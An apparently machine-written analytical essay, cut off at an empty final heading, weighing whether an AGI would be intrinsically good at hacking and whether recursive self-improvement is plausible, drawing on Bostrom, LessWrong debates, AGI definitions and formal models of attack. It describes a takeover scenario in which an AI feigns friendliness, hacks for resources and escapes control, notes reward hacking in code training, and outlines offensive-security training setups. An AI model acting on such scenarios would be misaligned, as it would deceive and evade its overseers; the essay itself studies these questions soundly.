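# Would AGI be intrinsically good at hacking, and is recursive self-improvement plausible?

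## The two claims and the complaint that they are assumed without argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the broad range of intellectual tasks people can do. Arguments about the dangers of AGI often rest on two claims. One is that an AGI would be a skilled hacker simply because it is an AGI. The other is that an AGI could raise its own intelligence, using each gain to make the next, until it far exceeded human ability. Since at least 2011, critics have objected that people who rely on these claims seldom argue for them, and that neither follows from the idea of general intelligence.

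Hacking here means finding and using weaknesses in a computer system to make it do what its owner does not permit. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to break its security. An exploit is the input or program that uses the flaw to produce an unauthorised effect. Suppose a shop's website inserts whatever a visitor types in the search box directly into a database command. The vulnerability is that the site does not keep the visitor's text separate from its own command. The exploit is search text worded so that the database treats part of it as an instruction and returns the customer list. Most real intrusions take more than this. An attacker may need to exploit several vulnerabilities in a row, use a stolen password, and trick an employee with a false email. Security specialists call such deception social engineering.

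Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which are then better at making the next ones. This process could continue slowly for decades or fade after a few rounds. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up until AI far exceeds human ability in a short time. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, and the novelist Vernor Vinge popularized it in a 1993 essay. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen breaks Vinge's essay into three steps: people build computers of at least human intelligence, those computers "rapidly and repeatedly" increase their own intelligence, and the world changes beyond recognition. The second step is the claim that recursive self-improvement will occur as an intelligence explosion.

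### What the claims are for

A newly built AGI would be a program running on someone else's hardware. It would have no money and no body, and its owners could switch it off. Anyone who argues that such a program endangers humanity has to explain how it would gain power. Hacking provides much of the explanation, because a capable hacker can steal money, take over other people's computers and reach equipment on the internet. A human-level AGI would be only about as able as any one of the world's eight billion people, and self-improvement would explain how it becomes more able. Each would also make the other easier, since the AGI could use stolen computers to improve itself, and a more intelligent successor would presumably be better at hacking.

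Both claims appear in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its sixth chapter lists the "cognitive superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary from an online reading group, gives six: intelligence amplification (bootstrapping one's own intelligence), hacking, strategizing, social manipulation, technology research and economic productivity. The AI could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and to escape human control. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself, until it does most of that work and an intelligence explosion follows. The AI then forms a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, escapes if it needs to, and finally acts openly.

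Bostrom qualified his list of superpowers. He defined a superpower as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, so an AGI that hacked as well as the best human professional would not have the hacking superpower. He also allowed that AIs might have very different skill profiles, meaning different levels of strength at each of many tasks, so he did not claim that every AGI starts out good at hacking. An AGI can also become good at it indirectly, because a machine with a few strong skills can use them to acquire others, and an AI that is good at AI research might build the abilities it lacks. On that route, the hacking claim depends on the self-improvement claim. A reader who accepts rapid self-improvement needs little further argument to accept the hacking claim, but a reader who doubts it needs a separate reason to expect an AGI to hack well,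 which the list does not provide.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis that raises a more basic objection. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant has a much larger brain, but it does not control what mice do. Davis identified a step in the argument, from being more intelligent to having some particular power, that needs its own support, though he did not prove that intelligence fails to bring power.

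### The word processor and its relatives

An early version of the complaint comes from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. On 22 November 2011, Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, posted *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* under the user name lukeprog. In it he began collecting objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion and asked readers for more. In the comments, Logos01 and faul_sname argued over what a human-equivalent AGI could do. faul_sname expected it to far exceed people in some areas, especially those where specialised programs already did, such as mathematics and chess.

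Logos01 called this a myth, writing that people assume an AGI will automatically be "hooked into" databases and able to pass its thoughts straight to other programs. Somebody could build such connections, but nothing guarantees them. Logos01 argued that expecting an AI to have the powers of computers because it runs on one is like expecting a word processor to beat video games for the same reason.

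The comment concerned access to databases and tools, but the same reasoning applies to hacking. Being made of software does not give an AI an understanding of software, any more than having a brain makes a person a neurologist. To break into a bank's network, an AGI would need to know how such networks fail and have some means of sending traffic to them, and neither comes with being a program. Logos01 made a parallel point about self-improvement, that there is no guarantee a given AGI could examine its own code and find better solutions than its makers had.

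faul_sname gave up part of the ground, denying any belief in automatic access and agreeing that Logos01 was right to oppose it. The defence that remained was about speed. A pocket calculator and a service that answers sums by post in four to six weeks give the same results, but the calculator is a far more direct aid, and faster access can mean more work done. This is a fair argument for an AGI that somebody has connected to tools. Developers have since made such connections routine, and the AI agents of 2026 run commands, search the web and call other programs. Logos01 was right that nothing in the concept required this.

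The analogy is weak in one respect, though. A word processor cannot learn to play games, whereas an AGI can by definition do the broad range of intellectual tasks that people do, and some people hack. The analogy works against the argument that an AI can hack because it runs on a computer, but not against the argument that it can hack because it can do what people do.

*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* lists a related objection from the computer engineer Jeff Hawkins, who held that intelligent machines, like people, will need time to train in particular domains. lukeprog replied that a superintelligent machine spread throughout the internet could learn from billions of sub-agents at once and share the lessons among them. But this reply assumes that the machine is already superintelligent and spread throughout the internet, which is what self-improvement and hacking are supposed to explain.

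A commenter, Morendil, suspected that people picture self-improvement as a scene from a hacker film, in which the AI finds the line of its code that sets the number of items in working memory, raises the number and doubles its power. Morendil pointed out that in a real system, that number may describe how the whole system behaves without appearing in any line of code. Another commenter, antigonus, complained that writers, including Bostrom, conflated two ideas: that smarter designers are better at designing minds, and that smarter designers find it easier to design minds smarter than themselves. An AI with an IQ of 180 might be much better than any human at building one with an IQ of 190, and still take longer to do it than humans took to build the AI with an IQ of 180.

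Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, had made a more general version of the complaint eight days before the thread opened. People at the Singularity Institute described their case as disjunctive, meaning that many separate paths lead to danger and only one of them has to be open. Kruel (2011), in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, replied that all the paths depend on the same assumptions. His example is Mary, who will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, thirsty, or in need of a coffee machine. Whatever her reason, the prediction also assumes that she has money and that the shop is open, which is easy to overlook. Kruel thought the shared assumptions about AI were implicit in the phrases "artificial general intelligence" and "explosive recursive self-improvement", and that writers had "largely ignored and left undefined" what those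 phrases presuppose. When these assumptions are spelled out, they form a series of statements that must all be true.

The logic is sound, but the number of statements alone is a poor guide to how likely they are to all be true. The probability that A, B and C all hold is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), so the size of the factors matters too. Five factors of 0.9 give 0.59, and five of 0.99 give 0.95. A statement that follows from the earlier ones has a factor of 1, so adding it doesn't lower the probability. If the ability to hack is part of what "AGI" means, then adding "and it can hack" to a scenario doesn't change its probability. One reader made much the same point to Kruel under the post, saying that without a sketch of which conditions are required, he had kept open the possibility that the risk was low but had not argued for it.

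Kruel came closer to the hacking claim in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, also from November 2011. He objected to the "unquestioned assumption" that intelligence is an abundant source of new abilities. He asked what would stop a computer emulation of a human toddler from quickly mastering social engineering, and answered that such skills depend on slow feedback from the world. He also asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone, which DeepMind's AlphaZero did in 2017. Chess is a favourable case, though, because a program can play itself millions of times without waiting for outside feedback.

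Some later critics focused on the security of the targets rather than the abilities of the AI. A commenter in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, a LessWrong thread from about 2015, remarked that takeover scenarios almost always involve hacking because hacking is easy today, and saw no reason why it should still be easy in ten years. *It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative*, a reply to one such scenario, adds that so many people and machines already hunt for bugs in the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) that they would have found any within reach. This assumes that a new kind of searcher would not find bugs the existing ones had missed.

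### How far the complaint is fair

The complaint that the claims are assumed without argument fits hacking better than self-improvement, which people have argued for at length, even if one finds the arguments weak. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated rapid self-improvement in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, three years before the LessWrong thread. Their collected volume runs to more than 700 pages and includes a 2013 technical report on the subject. The charge of overconfidence is easier to support. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A January 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) disputed that word and placed the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. In response to the objection that the case had too much theory and too little evidence, lukeprog conceded that the existing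 evidence was old and incomplete and that the papers then in preparation would not be enough.

Hacking more often appears as a step in a scenario. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, observes that authors often assert the catastrophe without much detail and point to certain capabilities as the explanation. It lists advanced nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement and superhuman manipulation, but not hacking.

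Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a recent scholarly version of the complaint. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases for work on existential or catastrophic risk from AI. They narrowed the 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of them read each paper. They report "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" and a habit of describing AI in human terms. However, they left out books and blogs, where they say most of the debate takes place, so their sample included neither Bostrom's book nor the Hanson–Yudkowsky exchange. They also studied existential risk as a whole rather than these two claims specifically. Their finding is therefore good evidence about how peer-reviewed papers discuss AI risk, but weak evidence about whether anyone has a sound argument for either claim.

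### Four strengths of "intrinsically"

Someone who calls an AGI intrinsically good at hacking may mean any of four things, and each needs a different kind of support.

| Strength | Applied to hacking | Applied to self-improvement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True by definition | "AGI" means, among other things, a system that can hack | "AGI" means, among other things, a system that can improve itself | An accepted definition that leaves the ability out |
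| True of any possible AGI | No system could be generally intelligent and lack the skill | No system could be generally intelligent and unable to improve itself | One coherent design for an AGI without the ability |
| Likely, given how developers would build AGI | The usual data, training and tools would produce a hacker | The usual methods would produce a capable AI researcher with the means to act | Evidence that ordinary development leaves the ability out |
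| True of existing systems | Current models hack well | Current models speed up the making of better models | Poor results in tests and in use |

A claim can be true "of any possible AGI" without being true "by definition". For example, the definition of an equilateral triangle mentions only equal sides, yet every such triangle also has equal angles. Similarly, a definition of AGI might mention only learning and reasoning, and hacking skill might still follow from it. Showing that it does would take a proof or something close to one. Tests can't show this, because an AGI that cannot hack might still be possible however many models turn out to hack well. But tests can show what current methods produce, which bears on what developers are likely to build next.

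People switch between these strengths without noticing. In *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, one commenter imagined a "200 IQ Stuxnet", named after the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which would attack infrastructure without improving itself. Another replied that such a thing already is a self-improving AGI, because anything with a real IQ is an AGI and anything smarter than human researchers can improve itself. This reply treats a question about what a machine could achieve as a matter of definition.

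Logos01 asked whether an AGI was guaranteed to have the powers of computers. The word-processor objection therefore denies the claim by definition and the claim about any possible AGI, but it does not count against the other two. Logos01 also thought superior skill unlikely, and expected early AGIs to be "idiots, not geniuses", mainly because simulations of neurons ran far slower than real ones. That forecast was about copying the brain in software, whereas today's leading models came from training neural networks on very large amounts of text and code. Kruel's doubts were mostly about likelihood. In 2011 no existing system was capable enough to test.

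In a later exchange, both sides argue about what is likely. *The bullseye framework*, an essay against predictions of AI doom, argues that "idiot savant" AIs are plausible, even likely, and gives the example of the chess champion Bobby Fischer, who believed wild conspiracy theories without playing any worse. An AGI should then be especially flawed at things its makers never meant it to do, such as conquering the planet. A reply points out that developers may well train an AGI in many of the abilities it would need for conquest, including cybersecurity, in which case its ability to hack would come from that training.

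## What counts as general intelligence, and whether hacking is already part of it

Whether AGI implies hacking skill depends on how AGI is defined. Some writers compare a system with people, task by task. The AI researcher François Chollet looks instead at how efficiently a system learns tasks that nobody prepared it for. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, look at how well it achieves goals across many environments. A system can be an AGI by one of these standards and fall short by another.

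### Matching people task by task

Most definitions of AGI compare it with human performance. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a typical one from Google DeepMind, which describes an AGI as "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A stricter definition requires an AGI to match skilled people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hacking is an intellectual task that some people are skilled at, so an AGI in the strict sense can, by definition, hack about as well as a professional, unless hacking is one of the few exceptions that "nearly all" allows.

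The argument is valid but achieves little, because anyone who doubts that machines will become good hackers can instead doubt that an AGI in this sense will ever exist, and the same evidence bears on both doubts. Suppose a company builds a system that equals the best people in law, medicine and physics but cannot break into a poorly defended web server. Its abilities are the same whether people call it an AGI with a gap or a near-AGI. It would probably qualify as an AGI under DeepMind's wording, since a system can do one task badly and still do "most" tasks well.

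Whether a system counts as an AGI also depends on which people it is compared with. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult in *A Definition of AGI*. They divide general intelligence into ten abilities, following the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each contributes up to 10% to an "AGI Score", and a system that reaches 100% counts as an AGI.

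Neither programming nor computer security is on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out "specialized economically valuable know-how" because they wanted to measure the abilities of one educated person rather than everyone's combined skills. Few educated adults could break into a company's network, so a system could score 100% without being able to do so. The list does include much of what a person needs to learn hacking, such as planning a sequence of actions, inferring unstated rules from feedback, and remembering new procedures, so an AGI by this standard would be well equipped to learn it even if it started with no training.

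*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) puts more weight on balance, treating general intelligence as adequate performance in every domain. This makes the choice of average important. A system that scores 100% in nine abilities and zero in the tenth has an ordinary average of 90%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) is zero. Even a stricter average can only reveal gaps in the abilities being measured.

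The LessWrong post *A bad definition of AGI* asks whether Hendrycks and colleagues mean that some AGIs would score 100% on their test or that all of them would. It rejects the claim about all AGIs, because a system might use its strengths in one area to make up for a serious weakness in another. Adding hacking to the test would raise the same difficulty, because a test that some AGIs would fail cannot establish that every AGI can hack.

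### Learning new tasks efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to using skill as a measure of intelligence. Developers can produce almost any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge of it or supplying unlimited training data, and the result reveals little about how the system would cope with something new. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a given range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge it has before it starts learning), its experience (the practice and data it receives) and the generalization difficulty (roughly, how far the tasks differ from anything in that experience). By this definition, if two systems have similar priors and get a similar amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

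On this definition, an AGI need not have any hacking skill, only the ability to learn it. With the manuals, practice machines and feedback that a human trainee gets, it should become about as good as the trainee. Without them, it might be unable to hack and still be just as intelligent. Even the ability to learn hacking follows only if hacking is within the range of tasks the definition covers. Chollet's range includes hacking, because he measures generality against the tasks that humans can handle.

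Chollet also argues against inferring a machine's intelligence from its skill. Playing chess at a high level shows that a person is intelligent, he says, because the person had to use a general ability to learn the game, but it doesn't show this for a program that reached the same level another way. Similarly, a machine that hacks very well may owe its skill to its training data and have little intelligence in Chollet's sense.

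In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker agrees that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet did not present his definition of intelligence as efficient learning as the only correct one. His benchmark, ARC, is a set of abstract puzzles that people find easy and that resist memorization. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that a high score may show aptitude for that class of puzzle more than general intelligence. If so, a system could do well on ARC and still be slow to learn how networks fail.

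### Achieving goals in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter condensed experts' informal definitions of human intelligence into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned that into a formula. In their framework, an agent sends an action to an environment, the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads and earns a reward when it is right. With fair coins the best strategy is always to guess one, but an agent that noticed a bias could do better by changing its guess. A hacking task fits the same framework. The actions are commands, the observations are the target computer's responses, and the agent earns the reward by reading a protected file.

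The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence, a single number.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
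- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Simple environments therefore count far more than complex ones. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

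The weights also limit how much a weakness at hacking can lower an agent's score. Suppose the shortest description of a company's network is 1,000 bits long, which is very short for a real one. Its weight is 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), so an agent that fails there completely loses at most that much from its score. Legg and Hutter infer from a very high score only that the agent does well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. That allows for exceptions, and computer networks could be among them.

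The exception would have to be narrow, though, limited to a weakness specific to computer systems as people happen to build them. An agent that could not plan several steps ahead or learn from failure would do badly in a vast number of environments, some of them very simple, which would lower its score. Legg and Hutter make the converse point about skill, using the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which scores very low despite its superb chess. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward ranks above Deep Blue because it makes some progress in many environments.

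The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no computer could run. Legg and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so, which means it would eventually lose even narrow weaknesses in those environments. It would need experience to get there, so even AIXI would have to learn to hack. It might not get the chance on a network that permanently locked out an intruder after one mistake.

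How much hacking counts on this measure also depends partly on choice. K depends on the programming language used to write the shortest program. Legg and Hutter expect reasonable languages to differ by only a few bits, but each bit doubles or halves a weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor on which the weights are based. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and argue that every weighting of goals and environments involves arbitrary choices. For any scale that ranks systems one way, they expect there to be another, about as plausible, that ranks them very differently. If they are right, there may be no fact about how much a system can lack and still be generally intelligent.

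### Four cases

We can consider a brilliant physicist who has never written code, a professional hacker, a program that emulates a poet's brain, and a language model trained on most of the world's public code.

| Case | Matches skilled people at nearly all tasks? | Learns new tasks efficiently? | Achieves goals in many environments? | Can hack now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist who has never programmed | No | Yes | Yes in simple ones, unknown in complex ones | No |
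| Professional hacker | No | Yes, and the hacking is evidence of it | Much like the physicist, since hacking carries little weight | Yes |
| Emulated poet | No | As well as the living poet | As well as the living poet | No |
| Language model trained on public code | Only if it has no serious gaps elsewhere | Uncertain, since its data may account for its skill | Depends on how it copes outside its data | Probably, as far as its data covers hacking |

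The poet, the physicist and the hacker all fail the strict test of matching skilled people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The physicist cannot translate Japanese or draft a merger contract, and the hacker probably can't either. Yet humans are the textbook example of general intelligence. Lowering the standard to what a single educated adult can do would include all three, but the definition would then no longer require hacking, since the physicist meets it without being able to hack.

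The emulated poet is the clearest counterexample to the claim that any possible AGI can hack. It is as intelligent as the poet was, but running on a computer gives it no insight into how computers work. It could learn, perhaps quickly. If it ran a hundred times faster than a brain, it could finish a three-year course in about eleven days, provided the exercises ran fast enough to keep up.

The language model, by contrast, may contain a great deal of knowledge about hacking but lack something that general intelligence requires. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in 2025, it scored zero on long-term memory storage. AI can therefore become skilled at hacking before AGI exists, and hacking skill alone does not show that a model is close to AGI.

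### Fodor's criticism of Bostrom

Arguments about AGI often shift between these meanings. Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, makes this complaint about Bostrom's book and faults it for giving almost no space to what intelligence is. He says Bostrom treats intelligence sometimes as the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, sometimes as a single measurable quantity like IQ, and sometimes as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends.

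Fodor then rates how plausible Bostrom's main claims are under each conception. If intelligence means the full range of human abilities, he rates it "highly likely" that a superintelligence would have all six cognitive superpowers, including hacking. He rates this "highly unlikely" under the other two conceptions, because planning skill or a high IQ may help with such abilities without being enough for them. Fodor considers a rapid rise to superintelligence likely if intelligence is a single quantity that can contribute to its own growth. He considers it highly unlikely if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, the conception that best supports the hacking claim, because there may then be no single thing to increase.

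This is a real difficulty for anyone who uses both claims in one argument, as takeover scenarios do, because they have to pick one conception and defend both claims under it. The ratings are less convincing, and Fodor calls them vague and subjective. They also cover all six superpowers together, so a low rating is little evidence about hacking alone. An AI that is good at planning might learn to hack even if it is hopeless at social manipulation.

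One reader of the post replied that self-improvement doesn't need a single quantity to improve, because an AI could make progress on several abilities at once. The reader also thought it plausible that a few features of the human mind account for nearly all of our reasoning ability. If something similar were true of machines, improving those few features would raise hacking skill along with everything else.

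### General ability and security skill in people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which gives some support to the idea of a common factor that psychologists call *g*. Legg and Hutter describe intelligence test scores as stable over a person's life and as good predictors of academic performance and success in other mentally demanding pursuits. Security work is mentally demanding, so general ability probably helps there too, but this is an inference from demanding work in general and doesn't show how much it helps in security.

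Even a strong link would allow many exceptions. Suppose, for illustration, that general ability and hacking skill had a correlation of 0.5 among people with the same training, and that both followed a bell curve. People two standard deviations above the mean in general ability, roughly the threshold for the top 2%, would on average be only one standard deviation above the mean in hacking. About one in eight of them would be worse at hacking than the average trainee.

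Training matters more at the start, because an untrained person has hardly any skill for general ability to affect. Chollet notes that people acquire the large majority of their skills and knowledge during their lives. He compares general ability to physical fitness. If people were tested on running, swimming and sit-ups, their results would correlate, and we could speak of a general factor of fitness. But a very fit person who had never been in the water would still need swimming lessons.

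A machine also needs to know how networks fail, whether that knowledge comes from training data, from practice or from something its makers built in. The correlation does not automatically hold for machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that performance on IQ-style puzzles correlates, at best, with one type of cognitive capacity in one species. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, in combinations that people rarely show. Language models can already beat the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this makes them human-level AGIs.

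People and machines also acquire experience differently. Two people who take the same test have similar brains and usually broadly similar schooling, but a developer can give one model every published report of a security flaw and give another model none. General ability might still correlate with hacking skill across models, but only tests on models can show whether it does. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence in machines largely without drawing on research on human intelligence.

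### Uneven abilities and what developers train for

The way developers improve their systems is one reason to expect uneven abilities. The pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist who made the comparison with Bobby Fischer, argues that developers will fix the flaws that matter for a system's main work, while flaws elsewhere will remain.

In *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AI's*, titotal imagines an AGI organised like a corporation, with a manager program that passes each job to a specialist program. Specialists tend to outperform generalists at their own tasks. ChatGPT, for example, could play chess, but much worse than a dedicated chess program. Such an AGI could hack if one of its specialists could, or if its manager could access an outside hacking program. Its makers could also leave out the hacking specialist, and most of the system would work as before.

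The main reply is that developers may train an AGI in cybersecurity and similar skills anyway, because the products they want to sell would need them. The reader who made this reply argued that running a multinational corporation has far more in common with taking control over people than chess has with judging conspiracy theories. Fischer's case is also a poor guide to hacking, because his beliefs did not affect his chess, whereas a programming assistant that misses a security flaw is worse at its main job. By titotal's own argument, developers will work to remove that weakness.

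Another reader answered that people train in all these skills too, and that it is almost impossible to find one person who outperforms 99.9% of workers in each of them. The first reader replied that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in nearly everything at once, whereas an adult usually improves in one or a few domains at a time. The second compared that improvement to a child growing from ten to twenty, who gets better at everything but has yet to specialise.

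They were arguing about whether one AI could outdo all its rivals at everything, which is much harder than hacking competently. A general system might be worse at hacking than a dedicated hacking program and still be better than nearly everyone else. The argument from incentives gives good reason to expect competent hacking from an AGI whose makers sell help with programming and security, but much less reason to expect it from an emulation of a poet's brain or from a system whose developers deliberately kept security material out of its training.

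## Whether the nature of hacking makes it easy for a general reasoner

Hacking might suit a machine that can learn and reason, even if no definition of AGI mentions it. An attacker works mostly in text and code, can often tell at once whether an attempt worked, can easily try again, and has a large technical literature to draw on. Few skilled jobs have all four features. A surgeon cannot repeat the same operation thousands of times in a day, and a chief executive may wait years to learn whether a strategy was right. This argument does not rely on the mistake Logos01 complained of, which is to assume that a program understands software because it is software.

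### Why these features help a machine learn

The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) that before an AI could invent a hack of any system, including a tax code, somebody would have to put the rules into a form a computer can process, set a goal, and provide feedback on how well the AI is doing. Chess meets all three conditions, but most human institutions don't, and Schneier expected their ambiguity to protect them for a while. Software already meets the first condition, because a program is a formal set of rules.

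Hacking also doesn't require a body, because it is done by working with symbols. A language model can read source code, error messages and logs of network traffic directly, since they are all text. It can act by writing commands for a computer to run.

Automatic checking matters because developers train these systems with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat rewarded behaviour. Developers can run millions of attempts if a program can check the results, but only a few if a lawyer has to read every draft of a contract. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes as a general rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

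The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes such training. The model receives a software project and a description of a known bug, and has to construct an input that triggers it. OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, supplied tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. Checking the model's answers was difficult because a large program may crash in dozens of ways, so a crash alone doesn't show that the model found the right bug. One existing check accepts an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. This check gives the wrong answer if the repair was incomplete or if unrelated changes affected the result. Language models used as judges gave different verdicts on the same input. The developers instead compared the type and location of each crash with those in the original bug report.

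A bad check does harm because the model learns whatever earns the reward. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines the same problem in training models to repair code, where a wrong repair sometimes passes all the tests. Language models wrote extra tests to catch these wrong repairs, but 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct repair. Success at hacking can therefore be checked only to the extent that somebody has built a good check. It is easier to check whether a program crashed at a particular line than whether an attacker obtained something the owner would not have permitted.

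Being able to make many attempts with little effort helps an AI both in training and in use. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent tries. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 658 practice targets built from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each target runs in a container, an isolated software environment that a developer can restore to its starting state. An automated method sets up each target in minutes, a task that used to take experts weeks. An attacker can't reset a live network this way, and a few failed attempts may lock an account or alert the owner.

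A model can learn some hacking from text before any practice, because security specialists publish flaws, classify them and describe how attackers used them. These records also help defenders. *Minerva* (2026), for example, trains models to analyse threats and scores their answers automatically against standard lists of attack techniques and software weaknesses, with partial credit for an answer in the right family.

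### Cho's formal version

In *What is the AGI in Offensive Security?*, Cho (2026) argues formally that any hacking task on a digital, computable target reduces to manipulating strings of symbols, which is the kind of work language models do. The argument also assumes that all the target's inputs and outputs consist of distinct symbols.

Cho starts with the target and treats it as a state machine, meaning a set of conditions that a system can be in and rules for moving between them:

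M = (S, Σ, O, g), with g: S × Σ* → S × O*

- S is the set of states. On a real computer, one state includes the entire contents of memory and disk.
- Σ is the set of input symbols, such as the 256 possible bytes, and Σ* is the set of all finite strings of them.
- O is the set of output symbols, and O* is the set of all finite strings of those.
- g takes the current state and an input string, and gives the next state and the system's response.

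Cho's example is a server with a login prompt. It starts in a state of waiting for a username, and when one arrives it moves to waiting for a password. The correct password moves it to a logged-in state and produces a welcome message, while a wrong one produces a warning and leaves it waiting for a password.

The attacker is a policy, which here means a rule that takes the record of the system's responses so far and gives the next input to send:

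π: (O*)* → Σ*

The record can also include the attacker's own earlier inputs. In the login example, a simple policy tries a list of common passwords with one username until it gets a welcome or lockout message. A more sophisticated policy would use the error messages to choose its next input. The target and attacker then form a loop in which each one's output is the other's input.

Four lemmas, or intermediate results, follow.

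1. **Lemma 1.1** states that one string can represent any finite interaction. Put one marker before each input and a different marker before each response, then join everything in order. A whole login attempt becomes a single line of text from which a reader can recover every step.
2. **Lemma 1.2** states that a language model can take in such a string whatever symbols it uses. Number the symbols, write each number in binary, and add a separator after each.
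3. **Lemma 2.1** states that every computable policy has a finite description. A computable policy is a program, and a program is a string.
4. **Lemma 2.2** states that some language model can approximate the policy.

The fourth lemma has a formula:

Pr_θ(x | h) ≈ δ_π(h)(x)

Here h is the history so far and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The left side is the probability that the model sends x next. The right side is 1 if x is what the policy would send, and 0 otherwise. So with suitable parameters, the model would nearly always make the skilled attacker's move.

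Cho also defines L_exploit, the set of input strings that take the target from its starting state to the state the attacker wants. Hacking the target means producing one of these strings. Cho does not claim that current models are good enough to do this unaided. The framework leaves out human thought, and therefore social engineering, as well as analogue physical processes and much of the complexity of hardware.

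### Where the proof stops

Lemma 2.2 states that suitable parameters exist but gives no practical way to find them. Cho's proof reaches them only "in the limit of sufficient data, capacity, and training". For example, if the owner of an encrypted file has lost the key, one possible policy enters the correct key at the first prompt. That policy is computable and has a very short description, and a language model could represent it by storing the key. Every lemma applies to this policy, but nobody can write it down because nobody knows the key.

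A close approximation can also fail over a long attack. A model that makes the right move 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making a hundred right moves in a row. It can recover from many mistakes if the target allows retries, but the lemma does not guarantee that it will.

Cho's lemmas also do not cover how much searching an attack requires. There are about 10^48 different strings of 20 bytes, so an attacker who can recognize a working input still needs some way to avoid trying them all. Skilled attackers narrow the search by understanding the program, but how much that helps depends on the program and the attacker.

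The target may also have no flaw to find. If the login server's owner has switched off remote access and the software has no mistakes, L_exploit is empty and even the best policy fails. Cho acknowledges that many questions about what programs do are undecidable, meaning no single procedure answers them correctly for every program. Whether L_exploit is empty is in general such a question, although an attacker or defender may still be able to answer it for a particular program.

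The argument's main weakness is that its lemmas apply to far too many tasks. Translating a novel, filling in a tax return and playing chess by post are also exchanges of strings. If being representable in symbols made hacking easy, it would make all of these easy, along with every unsolved problem in mathematics. Cho says the paper is mainly about what hacking is structurally, and it answers that question reasonably well. It also shows that some language model could in principle follow a skilled hacker's strategy, but not that every generally intelligent system could, so the emulated poet remains a counterexample to the claim about AGI.

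### Encryption as the counterexample

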